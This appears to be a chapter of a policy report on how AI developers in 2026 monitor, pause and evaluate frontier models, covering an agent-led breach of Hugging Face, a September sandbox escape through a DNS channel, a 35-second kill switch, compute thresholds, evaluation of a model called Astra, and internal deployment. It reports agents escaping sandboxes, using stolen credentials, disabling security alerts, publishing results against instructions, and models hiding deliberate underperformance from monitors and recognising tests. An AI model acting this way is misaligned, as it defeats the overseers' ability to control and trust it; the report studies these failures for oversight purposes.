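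OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also calculated that the monitoring it had in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after it knew what to look for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed to another difficulty. The agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

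### What OpenAI paused in the summer

OpenAI's first "pause" consisted of several decisions, each covering different work. Immediately after the attack, the company stopped its most advanced models from producing output in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then decided, one job at a time, what could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates that pause to late July.

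In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, after finding that the model might have critical hacking ability. The two-week pause was broader and also covered other models. By 18 August, reinforcement learning (RL) had resumed, but the company was still holding back its largest planned RL run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI did not name the people who made these decisions or the finding on Astra. The government does not seem to have forced the delay to Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the attack had made them more urgent.

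OpenAI said the cost and delay to its research were great but gave no figures. Business Today reported that Glaese, who oversees research and safety, said researchers could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. According to Forkast, she told another interviewer that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first, so teams working to make models more capable probably waited longest.

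The new monitoring requires ongoing compute, which OpenAI put at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treated this as a fifth of an entire computing cluster, which is a large overestimate. If the monitored work used 30% of a company's chips, the monitoring would need another 6%. That is still a lot of expensive hardware, which makes it easier to see why executives in a hurry would have resisted the monitoring before the attack.

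### The September escape

On 20 September an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post without using the live internet. Its search tool returned nothing useful, but the agent found it could still reach the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used that system to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more.

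OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour about 15 minutes after the first answer arrived. A human reviewer picked up the alert three minutes later, according to Dalmacija Danas' Croatian report *OpenAI zaustavio rad na najnaprednijim AI modelima*. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quoted the company's account.

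OpenAI abandoned that model's training, even though its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour. It also paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Again, it did not say who made the decision. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for the risks of AI that improves itself, announced that the models would stay paused until the company had hardened its systems further.

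OpenAI used this 11-day pause to find software flaws as well as fix them. It had teams of agents try to break out of its sandboxes, and they succeeded by using flaws that nobody had known about. The company resumed training on 1 October after fixing these flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

As Kahn concluded, the steps OpenAI took after July were insufficient, since an agent escaped about a month after the company announced them. The company called this escape "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. Its monitoring had clearly improved. In the spring, agents used the internet for weeks before the leaders handling the July incident understood what was happening, while in September a reviewer had the alert within 20 minutes. The main delay was now in stopping the run. There may also have been other incidents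 that had not yet been found. Kahn reported that the research group Transluce had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

### What a working stop requires

To stop a model, a company needs an alert that reaches someone who understands it, a person with the authority to act, a time limit, and a technical means of stopping it. OpenAI lacked at least one of these in May, June and September. In May somebody noticed the problem, but the warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident. In June the staff who received the alert chose to let the test continue. In September the alert worked, but the automatic stop failed and people did not know what to do.

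Authority was already unclear in August, when OpenAI listed "decision rights" among the things it still had to clarify, including who could pause an activity and who could approve restarting it. When tests resumed in July, agents regained internet access within about a day, so restarting an activity deserves as much care as pausing it.

OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes to send an alert and 30 more to rule out a false alarm. The first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system detects something worrying, which may be some time after the activity began. The second limit applies only to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't clear the alert in time, OpenAI said they are "expected to pause the activity".

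eWeek reported that the flagged process would be halted immediately at that point, which suggests an automatic cut-off. The company's wording leaves the job to people, and in August it was still building a tool to end tests if nobody responded. If the September alert was of the most serious type, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

The rule may be too slow for the worst cases, even if everyone follows it. During the Hugging Face attack, agents began sharing live credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted secrets from a server.

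On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a model's output during research. As Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explained, it works in four steps:

1. A researcher starting a job that uses agents must link it to an approved *safety case*, a written argument that the job is safe to run.
2. Control Room gives the job an identification number.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, the servers running the model check that the number is still valid.
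4. If someone or something orders a stop, Control Room cancels the number and the servers refuse any further requests.

The cut-off takes at most 35 seconds, and if Control Room fails, the model servers refuse every request. OpenAI put the control on these servers because researchers constantly change the code for individual jobs, which could easily break a safeguard placed in that code. The job's code may keep running after the cut-off, but it gets no further output from the model.

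Control Room is an improvement on July, when responders had to spend days tracking down running copies of a model. But the 35 seconds begin only when a stop instruction arrives, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* pointed out. If staff had argued for two and a half hours before sending one, Control Room would have saved them very little time. CIOL also noted that OpenAI had not published how often it had used the system or how many of those stops were false alarms.

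The system suits RL and testing, where the danger comes from what the model does. During pre-training, the model mostly does not generate output, so cutting off output would not stop the run. Engineers would have to halt it themselves, but they would normally have more time because a model that is only learning to predict text is not using tools.

The people who might order a stop also need to know that they won't suffer for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this protection to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without punishment. An OpenAI employee who had read the executives' answer to the emails about monitoring would have had reason to doubt that ordering a stop would be welcome.

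### Can a compute threshold catch a training run?

Some laws identify powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. For example, a 2025 US export rule, since withdrawn, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) examines what such a count should include. This is hard to settle because training is not a single event whose size the company knows in advance.

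That is nearly true of pre-training. Engineers estimate its size as 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose Heron has 500 billion parameters and learns from 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

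Heron is 10% below the threshold, and the company knows this before it starts.

The company then trains Heron with reinforcement learning (RL). Heron generates 3 trillion tokens while attempting tasks, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Training on those attempts takes another six operations per parameter for each token. The company also runs two similar RL branches that it later abandons.

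Suppose Heron was also trained partly by *distillation*, in which a company trains one model on the output of a stronger one. An unreleased teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, itself trained on 40 trillion tokens, generated 2 trillion of Heron's pre-training tokens. The table adds each activity in turn.

| Activity | Operations added (× 10^26) | Running total (× 10^26) | Over the threshold? |
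|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Heron | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| Learning from RL attempts | 0.09 | 0.99 | No |
| Generating the RL attempts | 0.03 | 1.02 | Yes |
| Generating the teacher's text | 0.04 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Two abandoned RL branches | 0.24 | 1.30 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 2.40 | 3.70 | Yes |

Heron's training compute comes out at 0.90 × 10^26 or 3.70 × 10^26 operations, depending on what the company counts. If it counts all of the RL, Heron crosses the 10^26 threshold late in that stage, perhaps because a team leader let a promising run continue for another week. Nobody at the company decided to train a model above the threshold, and the lawyers might not find out until afterwards.

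The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only the compute used in end-to-end training and leaving out repeated computations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues objected that this would let developers hide much of the work behind a model. They would count nearly everything, including the training of a teacher model, but leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a law does not penalise safety testing. They cited DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the stronger model that had helped to teach DeepSeek-V3.

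Their broader rule is better at preventing evasion but harder to apply. If Heron's teacher also trained five other models, a regulator would have to decide whether to count the teacher's 2.40 against all six. Casper and colleagues accepted that some cases would remain unclear, such as basic research that later helps with a particular model.

It is hard to show that lawmakers think training is one event. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for further development of a model it already covered, so its drafters evidently expected training to continue after the first run. The narrow way of counting training comes from industry.

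A compute threshold is also practical because companies can measure compute early and outsiders can check it. For a model ten times the size of Heron, every method in the table would give the same result. The choice of method matters most for models near the threshold, including small ones that learned from a much larger teacher model.

Two models trained with similar amounts of compute can behave very differently. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, and some of its training had rewarded cheating. An official who knew only how much compute was used to train each model would have had little reason to worry about one more than the other.

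## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

Developers can tell little from compute about how a model will behave, so they also test each new model for dangerous abilities. The test scores alone do not determine whether a company may release the model. Staff first have to make a series of choices, and careful people could disagree about most of them.

### From a score to a finding

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI first chooses which dangers to track. Each must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. People have to judge what is plausible, and requiring dangers to be measurable leaves out those that nobody yet knows how to test for. OpenAI puts the danger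 of models copying themselves and resisting shutdown on a separate list for further research, because it considers its analysis too immature.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called *elicitation*. A model that refuses a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, so testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. Someone may later find a better method, so OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability. Someone still has to judge when the testers have tried hard enough.

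Next, staff compare the results with a capability threshold. Before running each automated test, OpenAI chose an *indicative threshold*, a score that would suggest the model may have reached the dangerous level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
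|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded two of the four thresholds on its plain scores, and three if refusals count as correct answers. Its true ability lies somewhere between these two sets of scores, because nobody knows how many refused questions it would have got right. OpenAI also suspected that two of the three tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold had become *saturated*, meaning that models now score too well for the test to distinguish between them. As a precaution, it treated Astra as having reached the High threshold, and said that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The framework describes this step as "holistic judgment", in which the scores inform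 the finding but do not determine it.

The indicative thresholds are judgements too. The 31% threshold for virology is roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert in a group of 36. For its newest tests of more extreme biological ability, OpenAI relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and admitted that choosing a number was difficult. It retired an older test partly because some versions of the model had inferred that each question had one right answer from the words "single_true" in a label the test's designers had left visible.

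If a model has crossed a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. "Sufficiently minimize" is the most important vague phrase in the framework. Staff can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they cannot determine by measurement how much remaining danger is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the framework for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". SAG is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

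Staff put all this in the reports that go to SAG, and they have to judge which limitations of the evidence are "notable" enough to include. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

Anthropic uses the vague word "low" in its risk ratings. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company rated four kinds of danger and put none above that level, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap that had lasted eleven months in its *classifiers*, the filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. Even if the tests of the model were accurate, the earlier rating had assumed more protection than the company had.

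### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI does not define how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes one "hardened".

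OpenAI relied on a few days of early results when it announced in early August that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. This standard was cautious because it let the company act before it had proof. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

Some of the most impressive evidence was also the least reliable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6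 Sol, and it discovered two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) while doing so.

OpenAI's security experts also told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the work but could not suggest ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, Astra got from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

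Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

An executive who wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have argued from the same evidence that Astra was only High. Two successful attacks in OpenAI's laboratory are not obviously "many", and Irregular's result could have supported the lower rating. OpenAI chose the stricter reading even though it had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

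### Why a Critical model could still be released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating does not forbid release, but it does require OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. After that, the decision again depends on whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

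OpenAI considered two dangers: that a criminal might use Astra for an attack, and that Astra might attack someone without being asked. The system card describes several layers of protection:

- *Refusals.* Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.
- *Restricted access.* With its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack. For approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, the figure was 92%.
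- *Misuse monitoring.* Classifiers check conversations and block dangerous answers. Four outside companies found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own searches found some that it then had to address.
- *Training against unauthorised actions.* OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.
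- *Monitoring of the model itself.* A separate system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause its work. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it steps in.

The card also contains evidence against release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more clearly.

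Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor. OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was more likely than its predecessor to respect restrictions. But the evidence for Astra's good behaviour comes from tests, and a model that can hide its intentions might behave well only while someone is testing it. OpenAI's partial answer was that Astra evaded monitors mostly when testers told it to, and that monitors that could see its actions as well as its reasoning caught far more sabotage. It also said it would not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", but did not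 say what the limit was.

Whether OpenAI met its own condition for continuing development is also debatable. The 2025 framework said OpenAI expected to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The September documents describe the dangers and the new safeguards in detail, and OpenAI could fairly say that this specifies them. But the documents mostly list measures and do not set a general level of protection that a Critical model must have. An outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken the rule.

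### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It applies if the company observes such a speed-up or expects one. If models improve much faster, staff have less time to understand and secure each one before the next arrives.

METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding on automated research. The finding relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. METR also objected that the report's argument left out the possibility of a substantial speed-up at an earlier stage.

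By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks were saturated. The company kept its risk rating at "low", but with less conviction. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it had doubled the speed. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credited the company with disclosing alarming information that it could have kept private.

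On 5 November METR published very different findings. It had examined internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. METR gave a wider range, roughly 1.3 to 3, for its broader conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast.

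The unreleased models mattered because, with only the public models, someone could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, as thezvi acknowledged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could also include three internal models that finished training between July and October. Outsiders had no access to those results, so they could not have produced the same estimate.

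METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The evidence that AI was the cause is weaker than the evidence for how fast progress was. Staff who used the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey in February, and a twelvefold gain is hard to reconcile with a pace of progress that only doubled. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, or may finish their own tasks much faster and then wait for experiments to run. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk, so outsiders cannot check the whole argument.

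In a separate review that month, METR concluded that the August Risk Report had understated the acceleration. The two estimates are closer than they look because Anthropic compared its speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's past speed. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on the index and now gain 19. If AI accounts for 6 of the 9 extra points, the models would still gain 13 without it, so AI has made progress about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic could then truthfully deny that AI had doubled its speed, even though its speed had nearly doubled since the earlier period.

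Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. In an amended securities filing, it said the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had read the evidence differently and had written that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" already seemed to have been crossed.

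Either route is enough under the policy, so this disagreement does not change whether Anthropic met the threshold, but it does affect how outsiders judge the August report. If the company had already observed a dramatic speed-up, outsiders would have more reason to ask whether it should have made the finding sooner. Anthropic's reading is still defensible. According to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, METR itself found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

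A threshold based on expectations lets a company act before the evidence is conclusive, which is useful when the danger is growing quickly. But it depends on forecasts, which even specialists can get wrong. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

### What weakens the evidence

Outside testers often have very little time. Apollo Research, a safety lab, had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It had fast access to a version with readable reasoning for only two of those days. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited time to study how easily people could monitor Astra, and it could not finish testing the model as an agent, which is how Astra would be most dangerous.

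Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

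A model can suspect a test and act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure does not mean that Mythos changed its behaviour that often. Even so, testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret. When Astra attacked outside projects in the institute's simulation, it sometimes noticed that the setting was fake, and it might have held back in a real one. But models from other companies had exceeded their limits after wrongly deciding that parts of real systems were simulated.

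OpenAI tried to allow for this by replaying more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is good evidence that Astra's improvement did not come only from recognising tests. But the method only detects awareness that a model writes down, and Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote.

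Finally, the product can change after the tests. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. On 29 September, nearly four weeks after the launch, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, to the system card. An always-on agent has more chances to do harm than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if a change means the old reports are no longer "reasonably applicable", so staff also have to decide whether to test again.

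### Does a safety test give a pass or a fail?

Companies have good reasons not to let a single score decide how risky a model is. OpenAI says its judgement takes account of how sound each test is. A fixed cut-off on the raw scores would have cleared Astra on hands-on biological knowledge because Astra refused so many questions. It would also have counted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench as proof of skill, though Astra may have remembered some of the answers. Fixed cut-offs also go out of date as tests become saturated. And a company that had to wait for a definite result could not have acted on Astra in early August.

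The disadvantage is that the company interpreting the vague words also has money at stake. Outside testers with enough access could check whether Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, but not whether that is "sufficient", because OpenAI has not said what would be insufficient. The same discretion let OpenAI rate Astra more strictly than it had to and then decide that its own safeguards were good enough.

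California's Senate Bill 53 leaves developers to choose the safety tests and interpret the results, so it does not depend on the idea that a model either passes or fails a test. That idea is easy to assume, and companies encourage it by talking about "thresholds".

Some tests do work as a simple gate. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation before its staff can use them widely as coding agents. A model that fails should not go any further, even if the product team wants it to. OpenAI's staff still choose the test and the pass mark, but they can do so before they know a model's score, when there is less pressure to let it through.

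## Using unreleased models inside the company

OpenAI's blocking evaluation controls a step that comes before any customer sees a model. Frontier developers usually use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic put the first version of Claude Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026. According to the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, it had still not released the model to the public four months later, although some outside partners had access.

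### Why the strongest models start inside

Companies use unreleased models internally partly because of timing. When a training run ends, the model works, but the company still has to finish the outside tests, the safeguards and the system card before release. Staff can use the model in the meantime.

The bigger reason is that the model can help the company with its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that a company that automates scarce expertise, including AI research, gains an advantage too valuable to give up. Sam Altman set OpenAI the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A company with such a system would want to use it to develop the next model straight away, whether or not it decided to sell the system.

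OpenAI also treats internal use as a test. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one experiment only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, rather than giving up as earlier models had, and published the results on GitHub, a public website for code. OpenAI paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access.

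OpenAI's argument for starting with a few users is sound, since its earlier tests had missed these failures. But internal use still had consequences outside the company. Although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, other people had already copied the model's method into their own work.

### What an internal model can reach

Customers use a model through an interface that limits and records what they do. Employees can often do much more. According to Kwon and Casper, they may be able to change the model's standing instructions, connect it to other AI systems, let it edit experimental code or let it launch training runs. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request, for research that refusals would obstruct.

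If Heron makes a bad change while repairing an outside customer's program, that program breaks. When an engineer at Heron's own company asks it to repair the code that scores training attempts, a similar mistake could alter how the next model behaves.

Misunderstandings can be dangerous too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages and turned off security alerts, because it applied the instruction to the monitoring system's notifications. A customer's chatbot could have made the same mistake, but it would have had no access to OpenAI's alerts.

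### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the company's fullest account of how a model moves from training to the public. It divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The details in the table come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

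| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | Main protection | Checks before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Limits on what the model can reach |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work outside the isolated systems | The model's own good behaviour, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
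| External deployment | Customers and the public | Good behaviour, filters and investigation after the event | Wider safety tests, a system card and, for the strongest models, outside testing |

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies on isolating it. The model may not have finished its safety training, and researchers sometimes run it at an unusual scale, as when OpenAI used about 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. Training also produces huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually.

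Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. Staff might use the model through an employee version of ChatGPT, and it can reach the internet, Slack, and OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. It monitors all use of frontier models at this stage, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Staff who use its coding tool, Codex, must generally turn on a feature that checks risky actions and returns them to the user.

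OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to internal models as to public ones. Kwon and Casper's general description of internal models as running with fewer safeguards is therefore partly out of date for OpenAI, though it still fits the research stage.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may review the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because the word is "may", the company could start using a model internally without SAG's review. SAG has a firmer role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose the incident, and if people disagree, SAG decides.

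The review before internal deployment also depends on alignment tests that may not work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety lab Apollo Research, cites tests that failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to misbehave. OpenAI's evidence is somewhat more encouraging. When it compared models' behaviour in tests and in real work, the models that did better in the tests generally did better in real work too. Some models respected warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. So the tests can help OpenAI choose between two models, but they are weaker evidence that either one is safe with the company's source code.

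### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's nearest equivalents to OpenAI's reviews are its periodic Risk Reports and the approval of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). This makes it clear who approves internal use, which is less clear in OpenAI's account of its three stages. But OpenAI reviews a model when it is about to gain access, whereas Anthropic could use a model internally for weeks before the next Risk Report describes it.

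The closest counterparts at Google DeepMind are its review councils, which act when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability rather than when it gains wider access. A model could gain access to the company's code without coming near such a level, or reach one while still in an isolated test.

How these companies approve internal use matters to people outside them. Over the year, models from OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, and Pistillo and colleagues trace these incidents to internal deployment, a term they use broadly. Under OpenAI's own scheme, the attack on Hugging Face began during a test in the research stage, so a stricter review before internal deployment would not have stopped it.

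### Handing research to agents

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. METR's estimate of the speedup is consistent with this.

Pistillo and colleagues call the process "handoff" and separate three kinds of job a company can give AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what happens next. They rely mostly on the companies' own figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

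The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" is the second-highest level on Anthropic's scale of automation, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. It means that agents complete most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct them and approve the result. At the level below, an agent does large pieces of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work had reached at least that level.

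Anthropic also reported that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. But an average doesn't show how agents' work is distributed across projects. If a company has 100 equal projects, a share of 26% could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that they lead every task in 26 projects and none in the rest. In the second case, people would be much less likely to notice if a whole line of research went wrong. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report figures for each kind of task.

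Companies have a strong reason to keep going. Anthropic found that Claude's working sessions consist of about 80% waiting for a person to respond. Take a session that lasts ten hours, with Claude working for two of them:

- If Claude works twice as fast, the session takes nine hours.
- If people respond twice as fast, it takes six.
- If Claude needs no response at all, it takes two.

A research manager under pressure to deliver would first look to reduce the time Claude spends waiting for human approval, and the quickest way to do that is to let Claude continue without asking. This becomes more tempting with each improvement in the model, because waiting for people takes up a larger share of the remaining time. The manager might be right that most of the approvals are unnecessary, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones matter.

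### How much of the work people read

Anthropic uses a set of automated monitors that can block an action before it happens. These monitors stopped about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Another monitor reads transcripts of agents' sessions afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand as possibly harmful.

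Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues worked it out from the number of flags, about 100,000 a week:

100,000 flags ÷ 2 per thousand = 50 million transcripts

100,000 flags ÷ 1 per thousand = 100 million transcripts

At Anthropic, people read about 50 transcripts a week, which is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts and about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before a person sees anything. These figures cover only the company's most-used internal platform.

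OpenAI's March 2026 figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions were sent for review. The two companies' numbers are not directly comparable because they measure different things. OpenAI also greatly expanded its monitoring after the summer.

Anthropic could not supervise the agents by having people read everything they do. If a person needed ten minutes for each transcript, reading 50 million a week would take more than 200,000 people working 40 hours each. Any realistic form of oversight has to use software to choose what people see, so Anthropic's safety depends heavily on how well that software chooses.

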